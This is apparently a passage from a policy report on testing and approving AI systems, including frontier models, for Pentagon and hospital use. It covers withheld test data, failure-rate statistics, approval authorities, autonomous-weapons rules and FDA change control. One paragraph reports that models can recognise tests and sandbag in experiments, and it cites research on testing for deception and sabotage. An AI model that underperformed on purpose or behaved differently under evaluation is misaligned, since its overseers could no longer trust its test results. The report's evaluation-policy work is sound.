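| Training | Teaching the model | Testers may not use it to judge operational performance |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings | It comes from the same population as the training data |
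| Test | Measuring what the trained model can and can't do | Developers and testers share it, so that both evaluate the model consistently |
| Independent test | Judging how the model will perform in operation | It has no item in common with the other datasets, and developers do not see it |

"Validation" has its machine-learning meaning here. A validation dataset helps developers tune a model but provides little evidence that the model will serve its purpose.

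Developers who know the test questions can fit the model to them, even without meaning to. Testers therefore withhold the independent dataset from developers, with help from a "trusted agent" appointed by the program manager. The data may be real, synthetic or a mixture. It must represent operations, include some examples unlike the training data, and allow for erroneous inputs. For the intelligence staff, testers could build several nights of reports from a planning scenario, then add duplicates, garbled text, and a type of source that the developer never saw. The manual also provides for the dataset to grow over time.

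Testers must set criteria for judging whether their testing is adequate. The manual's examples include measuring how much the test data differs from the training data and how closely the test data matches the operating environment. The first comparison requires access to the training data, which testers have under the manual.

A buyer of a frontier model has trouble following these rules. Suppliers rarely disclose what they trained on, so the buyer can't confirm that its test shares no item with the training data. And when a model runs on the supplier's computers, the buyer has to send the supplier the test questions. The dataset then stays secret only if the supplier doesn't keep the questions or train on them. The supplier should commit to this in the contract before the first run, because the buyer can't take the questions back.

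### Testing the model with its users

Under the manual, operational testers may examine the model by itself, but they must also examine it as part of the whole system, including its interaction with other components and its operators, and the consequences of its possible errors. The Pentagon thus requires testers to establish the effectiveness of AI in general for the application in which it is used, which matches the previous section's conclusion.

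The manual contains a long list of things to learn about the operators. Testers should find out:

- how often the system performs its assigned tasks correctly, and how often it does something nobody asked for
- whether users can predict and interpret what it does
- whether users notice unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm
- whether the instructions and other resources that users receive are good enough

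The hospital can use this approach at little cost. It could plant mistakes, such as a missing blood thinner or a doubled dose, in 40 of several hundred test drafts and count how many the nurses catch. If the model omits a medicine in 2% of drafts and nurses catch three quarters of the omissions, one in 200 patients would receive instructions with a missing medicine. Testing only the model or only the nurses would not reveal that rate.

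Even that estimate could be too optimistic. Nurses who know they are in a study will probably read more carefully than nurses at the end of a night shift. The model's own errors may also be harder to spot than those the hospital planted. This is why the Pentagon insists on realistic conditions, which for the hospital would mean its usual staffing and a normal number of discharges.

### The manual stops short of generative AI

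The manual leaves a large gap for buyers of frontier models. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck." It expressly excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning and "other advanced types of AI," though the Pentagon says it will update the manual when test procedures for them mature. Frontier models fall under the first exclusion because they generate text, and usually under the second because companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

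The manual lists hallucinations, the false claims that language models state confidently, among the things that might push a system outside its expected limits, and its glossary defines them. But it gives no method for testing a system that produces free text, where two good summaries of the same document might not share a sentence.

The duty to test still applies despite the exclusion. The Pentagon's general instruction covers the systems and services it acquires through its acquisition system, and a companion manual covers software. But testers lack a procedure written for generative AI, and it is less clear how far the duty extends when the Pentagon buys licenses for a commercial chat service.

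The gap remained in July 2026, when the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the December 2024 edition with no changes. The only newer testing manual on the list covered cybersecurity.

The Department of Defense's guidebook for developmental testers, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), recommends early testing of emergent behavior and of "calibrated trust," meaning that people trust a system about as much as it deserves. But a guidebook for developmental testing can't replace a procedure for operational testing. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the Pentagon and other agencies to refine the Pentagon's frameworks for responsible and generative AI. The plan also called for an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies, which would matter to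 the staff in the example.

A defense law enacted in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, documentation requirements and test procedures, and the level of assessment must depend on the risk of the use. The team must finish the framework by June 1, 2027, and the Pentagon must assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028.

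Unlike the manual, the law does not exclude generative AI, but it may not lead to independent testing. Its stated purpose includes enabling the "rapid development or procurement" of models, and its list of required team members includes acquisition executives but not the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Secretary may add other members, and the director should probably be the first.

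### A paper test of the acquisition rules

Lugo and Davis (2026) asked in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* whether existing rules tell a program office what to do. They took two imaginary programs through the planning stage of the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. One was for an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

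Lugo and Davis examined five concerns for each program and rated the guidance on the AI system as explicit, partial or absent. Only testing had explicit guidance. Guidance was partial on data, cybersecurity and traceability, management over the system's life, and human oversight. For example, the rules required the program office to secure rights to its data but set no minimum standards for labeling it or recording where it came from. The same rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner in the areas where they compared the programs, because its data already had owners and its outputs were predictable.

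The core instructions contain little about performance that varies from run to run. Lugo and Davis rated the testing guidance explicit only because supplementary documents from the Pentagon's AI office cover it. A program office that overlooks those documents may write tests suited to ordinary software.

The study is useful but limited. One analyst did all the rating, and the study measures what the documents tell people to do, which may differ from what program offices do. Its table of principal documents lists the 2020 testing instruction but omits the AI manual and the 2024 instruction that replaced parts of the earlier one. Including the manual might have strengthened the rating for the targeting system but would have done little for a generative model. Lugo and Davis themselves warn that their findings may apply less to simpler office tools such as GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform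 for commercial chatbots.

### Who runs the tests for the FDA

The FDA normally doesn't test the devices it authorizes. The manufacturer designs the tests, chooses the hospitals and patient records, runs the study or pays someone to run it, and submits the results. FDA reviewers, the independent party in this system, read the results and can question the methods, demand more evidence or refuse authorization. In the Pentagon's system, the independent party runs the test itself.

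A reviewer can catch a poor statistical method or a study that left out older patients, but will find it much harder to catch a manufacturer that tested its device on records from five hospitals and submitted only the three best results. The Pentagon's withheld dataset protects against this selective reporting because the developer doesn't choose the data.

The depth of evidence varies too. In Shroff's count from the previous section, only about 2.5% of authorized AI devices had links to registered prospective trials, in which researchers fix the plan before they collect results. The other devices may still have evidence, because many manufacturers run retrospective tests on stored images and the count leaves out unregistered prospective studies. But stored images can't show how doctors will respond to the software, which the Pentagon's testers would consider a large part of testing.

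The FDA's approach has the advantage of covering every device that needs marketing authorization, however small the company, while the Pentagon's central test office oversees only the programs on its list. If the hospital's discharge tool isn't a medical device, neither covers it, so the hospital has to test the tool itself and needs to know how much testing is enough.

### How many clean runs are enough

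If the hospital runs its tool on 299 patient records and every draft lists every medicine, it can claim with 95% confidence that the tool omits a medicine in fewer than 1% of drafts.

If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, each draft would have a 0.99 chance of being complete. The chance that 299 independent drafts were all complete would be 0.99^299, or about 4.95%. At any higher failure rate, a clean result would be less likely. The hospital can therefore reject a rate of 1% or more, knowing that this method would mislead it less than one time in 20.

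In general, if p is the failure rate to rule out, the required number of clean runs n is the smallest whole number that satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1% requires 299 independent runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995. Dividing three by the number of failure-free runs gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so 1,000 such runs support a rate below about 0.3%.

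At a hospital that discharges 40 patients a day, a 1% failure rate would mean a faulty draft every two or three days, and a 0.1% rate would mean one every 25 days. Ruling out the smaller rate takes ten times as many runs. Someone has to check every draft against the record, and at ten minutes each, 2,995 drafts would take about 500 hours.

If the hospital is willing to tolerate one failure, it needs 473 runs to support the same 1% claim, and it has to choose that rule before it starts. It can't simply keep testing until it gets 299 clean runs in a row, because a system that fails more than 1% of the time will eventually produce such a streak. If the developers fix the instructions after a failure, a fair retest needs new records, because they have already seen the old ones.

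Good products also often fail this test. An application with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. A buyer that wants a reasonable chance of a clean result needs an application with a true failure rate well below the stated limit.

All this assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble real use. Jamison (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance in February on the statistical validity of AI benchmarks, but no statistical method can correct a test whose cases do not resemble real use.

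### Where the assumptions fail

Independence is the easier assumption to violate by accident. Suppose the hospital has only 30 suitable records, runs each one ten times, and gets 300 clean drafts. If failures depend mostly on what is in the record, those drafts amount to only 30 independent cases, which can rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%. Repeating runs is still worthwhile because a model can give different answers to the same input, but it doesn't replace testing more patients' records.

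Making a test resemble real use is harder with a frontier model because the model accepts almost any text. Suppose the tool works perfectly on typed medicine lists but fails on 10% of scanned lists from other hospitals. If one patient in five arrives with a scanned list, the true failure rate is 2%. A test that used only typed lists would find no failures, however long it ran. The hospital can get roughly the right mix by sampling its own recent discharges, but nobody can draw a fair sample of everything staff might type into an open chat window, especially before they have started using it.

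At one summary a night, the intelligence staff would need ten months to collect 299 summaries and more than eight years to collect 2,995, so testers would have to use archived or invented reports. An enemy can also choose some of the inputs. If it discovers a report format that makes the application drop the next item, it will use that format on the night that matters most. The average failure rate over ordinary nights does little to predict what will happen on that night, so the staff needs to test with deliberate attacks as well as a large sample. The manual calls for testing AI systems against attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data, and evasion, in which someone crafts inputs to deceive the model.

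Suppliers train frontier models on enormous amounts of text, which can include published test questions and answers. A model trained on the answers may score well without being able to do the task. This is one reason a supplier's benchmark scores are weak evidence for a buyer.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* takes a similar approach to the Pentagon's. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment on data it withholds from the developers. The program began in July 2026 with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It doesn't yet help much with discharge instructions, but it shows that a public body can test models on withheld data for many buyers.

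Patient records and classified reports are unlikely to appear in a supplier's training data, so both example buyers may get better tests from their own archives than from anything they could download. The hospital could also use records of patients discharged after the model's training ended.

**Models that recognize tests.** The calculation assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. That holds for a thermometer, but a frontier model can sometimes pick up clues that a situation is artificial. Researchers have seen models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Pistillo and Stix cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately performed below their ability, a behavior known as sandbagging. Such experiments often give the model a reason to misbehave, so they don't show how often it would happen in a hospital. But they do show that a clean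 test record doesn't necessarily mean a model will behave the same way in use.

Pistillo and Stix, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, know of no evaluation that can guarantee a model will behave as intended. They compare testing to a background check, which can reveal warning signs but can't prove good character. They recommend testing for deception and sabotage during developmental testing, then repeating the tests in realistic settings, starting with low stakes and unclassified information. If something worrying appeared, the model would go back to developmental testing. They also want agencies to write down the expected results before testing starts and make follow-on contracts depend on meeting them.

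Apollo tests models for these faults, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but its reasoning is sound. The more a test resembles ordinary work, the fewer clues the model has that it is being tested. The hospital could run its tool on real discharges for a month and send the drafts only to reviewers, while nurses write the actual instructions as before. The model would receive the same input as in normal use, so it would have little basis for treating the month as a test. Those discharges would also be a good sample of the hospital's patients.

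### When the model takes actions

Testing becomes harder still when a model acts as an agent, working through a task in many steps and using other software. The discharge tool might look up a patient's pharmacy, check its stock and book a follow-up appointment. If a task has 50 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 95% of the time, assuming that steps fail independently and any failure spoils the result. In practice, an early mistake can cause later ones, or the agent may notice a mistake and correct it, so testers have to run whole tasks to measure the actual success rate.

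*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways agents violate the assumptions of simple software testing. Repeating a test may produce a different sequence of actions. Components that each pass their own tests can still fail when they work together. Instructions such as "escalate appropriately" are too vague to check like a specification. The outside services an agent uses can change, and evidence collected before launch can become outdated.

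Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers and found that research is concentrated on how agents behave, the main subject of 105 papers. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence remains valid over time. These counts measure the amount of research, not its quality, and only one reviewer screened the papers. Still, a buyer who wants to know how long an agent's test results stay valid will find little research on the question.

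### GenAI.mil

The hardest case, commercial AI models, is already in use at the Pentagon. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to these models, starting with Google's Gemini. It added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By late September, the platform had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

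The testing that officials have publicized concerns security. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that ChatGPT joined the platform after months of security testing. The Pentagon has announced that the models cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorization for environments that hold sensitive but unclassified data. This is evidence about whether the platform protects information, which bears on survivability, but not about whether the models' answers are right. The Pentagon may well have tested their accuracy without publishing the results.

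Testing the platform's effectiveness would be difficult in any case, because it has no single mission. The Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can also build their own versions of the chatbot for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using the platform to write reports to Congress. An invented figure would be more serious in one of those reports than in a travel form, because it could mislead the people who decide the Pentagon's budget.

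*Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research*, a 2026 presentation from the Defense Standardization Program, gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who asks the platform to summarize the testing requirements in a military standard for microcircuits. If the summary leaves out a requirement, the engineer may skip a test on a part that ends up in a missile. According to the slides, hallucinations are more likely when a model relies only on public web data, and the solution is to connect it to the Pentagon's own data. Better data should help, but a model can still misread a document it has been given.

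Small failure rates matter when many people use a model. If two million people each ask one question a week and 0.1% of the answers contain a serious error, users will receive 2,000 such answers a week. They will catch some of the errors, but nobody can say how many without testing the users along with the model, as the manual requires for the kinds of AI it covers.

The new law defines a major AI system partly as one with at least 500 users a year, and GenAI.mil has several thousand times that many. If the platform is also part of an information system whose compromise would cause serious harm, which seems likely, the Pentagon must assess it by January 2028, about two years after launch. The law also calls for a process to submit, review and approve particular uses. This would give testers a stated purpose for each use, which they lack for the platform as a whole.

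Testers wouldn't have to wait for the framework. They could pick the ten most common or most consequential tasks and run 299 realistic cases of each, 2,990 in all, on every model the platform offers. An organization of that size could run them easily. Most of the work would be marking the answers, because someone who knows microcircuits, travel rules, or the defense budget would have to read each one.

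## Who accepts the risk

After testing, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough. At the Pentagon, this can take up to four decisions by different people: whether to buy a system, connect it to a network, field it if it is an autonomous weapon, and use it in a particular operation. People often confuse these decisions. "The Pentagon approved it" may mean only that a security official allowed the system onto a network.

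| Decision | Who signs | Main evidence | What the approval leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Milestone decision authority, or a contracting officer for a simple purchase | Requirement, cost, schedule, test reports | Whether the system is secure on a given network or suits a given mission |
| Connect | Authorizing official | Security plan, check of the safeguards, list of unfixed weaknesses | Whether the system's answers are right |
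| Field an autonomous weapon | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Realistic tests, training, safety measures, legal review | Whether a particular attack is lawful or wise |
| Use | The commander | The mission, intelligence, rules of engagement, legal advice | Whether the system works as its builders claim |

### The decision to buy

The milestone decision authority is the official who decides whether a major weapons program may enter its next phase. Milestone A lets a program mature its technology, Milestone B begins full development, and Milestone C begins production. The official is usually the acquisition chief of the military service that wants the weapon, or someone more junior for a smaller program. By approving a milestone, the official commits money and judges the program worth continuing at its expected cost and performance.

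An intelligence staff that wants a few hundred chatbot licenses may never deal with a milestone decision authority. A contracting officer signs the contract after checking that the price is fair and that the company can deliver. The officer relies on the staff to know whether the product meets its needs, and the staff may be relying on a sales demonstration. In that case, nobody has signed to say that the chatbot's summaries are reliable enough for intelligence work.

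The Trump administration wants faster purchasing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. For weapons, Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth ordered a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems. Vincent (2026) describes in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* a memo meant to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones.

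A planned Autonomous Warfare Command could also bring buyers and users closer together. Its organizers intend to discuss acquisition powers for the command with Congress by the end of December 2026 and to have it operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If it gets those powers, the same commander could buy drones and be responsible for how well they perform in combat. Special Operations Command, which already buys much of its own equipment, is a precedent. Combining the roles would shorten the argument between buyer and user, which would speed up acquisition but make mistakes harder to catch.

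### The decision to connect

Before a federal information system goes into use, a senior official called the authorizing official has to accept its security risk in writing. The result is an authority to operate, or ATO.

Under the risk management framework that NIST wrote for federal agencies, the system's owner first rates the harm that would follow if information leaked, someone tampered with it, or the system went down. The rating determines which safeguards, or controls, the system needs, from locked server rooms to rules for closing old accounts. An assessor checks the controls. The authorizing official then reads the security plan, the assessor's findings and a list of weaknesses with dates for fixing them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official can refuse, or approve with conditions.

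Few systems supply all their own controls. A system that runs in a commercial cloud relies on safeguards that the cloud company already operates and another official has already accepted. Security staff call this control inheritance, and it involves relying on evidence produced for someone else.

Suppose the intelligence staff's summarizing application needs 300 controls. The cloud company alone might supply 170 of them, such as guards, backup power and encrypted disks. Another 80 might be shared. For example, the company provides logging software, but the staff has to switch it on and read the logs. The staff supplies the last 50, which include deciding who gets an account. The staff's assessor therefore has to examine those 50 and the staff's part of the 80. The authorizing official accepts the other 170 based on the earlier approval.

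This arrangement is sensible because customers don't each have to repeat the same inspection. But it works only if the staff uses the cloud service as approved, and the staff also inherits any weaknesses the earlier official accepted.

An inherited approval is no evidence that the model's answers are right. An analyst could log in with a valid card, upload 60 reports over an encrypted connection to an approved server running the model, and get back a summary that leaves out the one report that contradicts the others. Every control would have worked. Nobody would have stolen or altered anything, and the log would show exactly who received the bad summary and when. The summary would also have "integrity" as computer security defines it, meaning that nobody has improperly changed the information, because it arrived just as the model wrote it.

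If the staff replaced the model with a program that strings random words together, that program would inherit the same 170 controls from the cloud. NIST's catalogue includes a control for checking that a program's output is consistent with what its owner expects, but it is mainly a defense against attacks, such as one that tricks a database into returning every record it holds. The control might detect a 400-page summary, but it would not detect that a summary had left out one report.

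A private hospital does not need an ATO. Federal health privacy rules require it to assess the security risks to patient records and to name a security official. That official could properly approve how the discharge tool handles records without knowing whether its drafts leave out blood thinners.

### Project Gatekeeper

Vendors complain constantly about how slow ATOs are. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reports that the usual process often takes months. On October 23, 2026, the Army launched Project Gatekeeper to automate much of the work. A vendor uploads its code to an isolated part of the Army's software platform, which tests it against Army security standards and returns the results almost immediately. The Army's acting chief information officer, Gabe Chiulli, wants a company to be able to log in and get a "green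 check mark" within minutes.

Vendors can do this before bidding for a contract. For now they need a Defense Department access card, but the Army plans to open the system to the public through the government's Login.gov accounts. David Wright, chief architect at the Army's software center, said the aim was to make the process more accessible without lowering the security requirements.

That is a real improvement for a small company that would otherwise wait months to learn about a fault it could fix in an afternoon. It does much less for a buyer worried about a model's accuracy. The code for a summarizing application may be a few thousand lines that send reports to a hosted model and display the reply. Gatekeeper could find a password left in that code, but the behavior that matters most comes from the hosted model, which isn't part of the code.

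The Army also plans to add frontier models to Gatekeeper to strengthen its security tools, combine the tools' reports and help decide which weaknesses to fix first. Like the intelligence staff, an official who relied on the combined report might miss an important finding because the model left it out. The Army could check for such omissions by planting known flaws in sample code and counting how many appear in the combined report.

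Gatekeeper is part of a wider effort. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that department-wide guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8, 2026. As software gets cheaper to write, officials will have more to approve, so some automation is probably unavoidable.

### The decision to field an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons have the most demanding approval requirements. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator action. Unless a weapon is exempt, it needs two rounds of approval in addition to the ordinary ones. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it before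 formal development, which in a major program starts at Milestone B. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

Before development the officials look mostly at designs, test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding they must verify, among other things, that:

- commanders and operators have been shown to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"
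- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action
- the military can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior
- someone is watching for changes in the surroundings, the data and the way units use the weapon
- operators have adequate training and can understand the controls
- lawyers have completed their review

The directive requires programs to minimize failures, but it defines this as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. It gives no number, so the three officials have to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

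A weapon built on a hosted frontier model would have trouble meeting the requirements on this list. The military can't quickly reprogram a model that only the supplier can retrain, though it could change the instructions or the software around the model. The directive also calls for technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, a requirement that is hard to meet when the supplier keeps the training data secret.

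But a frontier model is more likely to suggest targets than to fire at them, and the directive has different rules for that. A weapon system is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds, ranks and recommends them. The directive exempts semi-autonomous systems from the senior review. It also exempts certain supervised defenses that shoot at objects such as incoming missiles, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons, so it does not apply to the intelligence staff's summaries.

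The 2023 directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further human action, though many people think it requires a human to approve every attack. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen quotes an Army colonel and a four-star general who believed this, and shows that the policy at the time contained no such rule. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a 2026 news report from NOTUS, quotes a defense official who still cited the directive when claiming that the military always keeps a person in the loop. That may describe what the military does, but the directive does not require it.

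Allen also reported that, as of 2022, no part of the department had sought the senior review, and took this as evidence of how demanding it was. But programs could also have avoided the review by designing their weapons to fit an exemption. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is true today, because the Pentagon has declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons (DefenseScoop, 2023).

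The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A provision of the fiscal 2026 defense law, which AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* identifies as section 1061, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver. According to ETO AGORA, the notice is due within 30 days and must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

### The update due in September 2026

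In NSPM-11, President Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline or withheld the new text, although it cleared the 2023 version for public release. Until a new version appears, the 2023 rules are the best public guide to who signs.

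The order contains little detail about what will change. The new directive must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and requiring rigorous testing. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the 90-day deadline raised doubts about whether anyone had studied the risks properly. He asked how the update would keep autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He is partly defending his own work, but he has a point, since troops have good reason not to want weapons that might fire on them.

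The more important question for frontier models is whether the directive will cover software that chooses targets for other weapons. In *Defining Autonomy* (CSIS, July 2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still apply the definition to the drone or missile, even though the software directing a group of them may select the target. They want the definition to cover any such software that can select and engage targets without an operator. Tan (2026) favors a more modest update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

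Bondar and Mande are right that the location of the software shouldn't matter. If one program assigns targets to 500 drones, a review of each drone would miss the program that makes the decision. But their change would still leave out software that recommends a target and waits for a person to click "approve," however little time that person has to decide.

Congress may act on its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a defense bill approved in committee in June would write the senior review into law and require records of how systems select targets. Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, as summarized by her office (2026), would instead require an under secretary or the Vice Chairman to approve certain uses of AI in writing, including lethal targeting and domestic surveillance. A model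 that only recommends targets could then need a senior signature, because the requirement would depend on how the model is used.

### The commander's decision

The commander of the operation makes the last decision. Under Directive 3000.09, combatant commanders must use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as the military designed, tested and approved them, and must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. In NSPM-11, the White House keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use at every level. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, notes that this puts accountability within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

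A commander knows things that no test office could know months earlier, such as what is near the target today and whether the attack can wait. But the commander has to take most of the system on trust, including the data behind it.

Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records, reportedly out of date, labeled as a military facility. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a critic, Baker, who wrote that old information led the Maven targeting system to the site, which had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Baker blamed both the people who failed to update a database and those who built a system fast enough to make that failure deadly.

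If that account is correct, the other three approvals would probably not have prevented the strike. A milestone decision doesn't include checks of individual buildings, and a secure network can still carry outdated labels. The senior review covers whether someone is monitoring the data for changes, but software that only recommends targets doesn't need that review. The commander's staff was the last check. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports the same concern from a September hearing. A commander who approves targets faster than the staff can verify them is still responsible for those decisions but has lost much of the ability to exercise that responsibility.

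### The same decisions in medicine

In medicine, three parties share the risk. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device for a stated use. The hospital decides whether to adopt it, usually through committees that consider cost, safety and compatibility with existing systems. The clinician decides whether to use it for a particular patient, and in malpractice cases courts judge that decision by what a reasonably careful clinician would have done. The hospital can be liable too, for instance if it trained its staff badly.

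Clinicians can use a device in ways its label does not cover, which is called off-label use. The federal device statute does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. A doctor can therefore use software on a 16-year-old even though the FDA cleared it only for adults, if that is good medicine.

The manufacturer can't promote the same use. Advertising the software for teenagers would give it a new intended use, which would normally need a new FDA decision. The manufacturer may still answer doctors' questions, and FDA guidance from January 2025 lets companies share some scientific publications about unapproved uses. The difference makes sense because the doctor knows the patient and has to answer for the result, while the company stands to profit from every extra use and could skip the studies if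 it were free to promote unapproved uses.

Doctors' freedom to use products off-label fits frontier models badly. Off-label use requires a label, from which doctors can learn where the evidence stops. A general-purpose model that the FDA never reviewed has no authorized medical use to depart from. A doctor may still consult it, as one might consult a textbook or a colleague, but has no FDA decision to rely on for any use.

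Off-label use is also a decision about an individual patient. A hospital that builds an unreviewed use into software that runs for every discharge starts to resemble a manufacturer.

### When staff invent a new use

People usually use a model for more than the task they bought it for. For example, an analyst might notice that the summarizing application is good at spotting places that appear in several reports, and start asking it to rank buildings as possible targets.

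The contracting officer won't hear about the new use. The authorizing official has little reason to reopen the security approval, because the users, reports and network are the same. The three senior officials don't get involved either, since a person still selects the targets. That leaves the commander, who is responsible for the new use but never decided to allow it. The commander may see a ranked list on a slide without knowing that a summarizing tool produced it.

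The Pentagon's rules are stricter for autonomous weapons it has already approved. If the mission or the set of targets changes substantially, the weapon needs a new senior review. The department's AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 repeats, call for AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. But they don't assign anyone to sign off when an analyst thinks of a new use. In December 2025, Congress ordered a process for approving uses, which could fill this gap if it covers those that staff devise.

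A nurse might ask the hospital's discharge tool whether a patient should stop taking a blood thinner before having a tooth removed, but the hospital's committee approved the tool for drafting instructions. The nurse usually has no authority to change the prescription, and the doctor who does may never see the question. Clinicians' freedom to use devices off-label doesn't cover this case, because the tool has no authorized use to depart from.

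Neither buyer can rely on an existing signature, so each has to make a rule. The simplest rule is that an approval lists the permitted uses, and any other use needs a new approval from the same person. That person should be able to approve a harmless use, such as reformatting an appointment list, in a day, because staff will stop asking if every request takes three months.

### What the risk owner needs to know

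A named person who accepts the risk is one of the easier requirements to carry over. Federal agencies already need an authorizing official for security. For accuracy, either buyer can name an owner tomorrow without the supplier's consent. The difficulty is giving that person enough information to make the signature worth something. At a minimum, the owner needs to know:

- which uses the approval covers, and which obvious ones it excludes
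- how often the application fails when its normal users are checking it, and what happens to someone when they miss a failure
- which version of the model and instructions the testers used
- which evidence came from the supplier or the cloud company, and what it was evidence of
- who can switch the application off, and how the work gets done while it is off

The owner also needs the power to say no. A chief information officer can judge the security controls but probably not the harm a missing blood thinner could do, so the hospital would do better to choose a senior clinician, with the security official's approval as one input. For the intelligence staff, the natural owner is the senior intelligence officer, who knows what harm a missed report could do and can tell the commander which products came from a model.

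In the earlier example, one patient in 200 went home with a medicine missing from the instructions. At 40 discharges a day, that is about 73 patients a year. Before signing anything, the owner should see that number alongside the equivalent number for instructions that nurses write without the tool.

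## How a predetermined change control plan works

A risk owner signs for the tested version of a product, but software changes often. The FDA has the same problem with the devices it authorizes, and its main solution is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The FDA rules on those changes when it rules on the device.

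### Why one approval isn't enough

Normally, a company has to go back to the FDA before making a significant change to an authorized device. A device cleared through 510(k) needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if its intended use changes in a major way. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and covers most changes that affect safety or effectiveness at all. The company documents smaller changes in its own records.

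This suits a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years, but not software that the maker can improve by retraining it on new patients' data. A company that retrained its model every three months could have to file four FDA submissions a year for the same routine work. As *Predetermined Change Control Plans* points out, a one-time approval assumes that the product will not change. Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked," meaning their algorithms could not adapt over time. A locked model also has a risk, because hospitals buy new scanners and treat new kinds of patients while the model stays the same.

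### From discussion paper to guidance

The FDA proposed the plan in a 2019 discussion paper on AI software, but the idea had simpler precedents. In the webinar FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), Jessica Paulsen of the FDA gave the example of expiration dates, which a manufacturer could generally extend without a new 510(k) if it used the test method from the original application.

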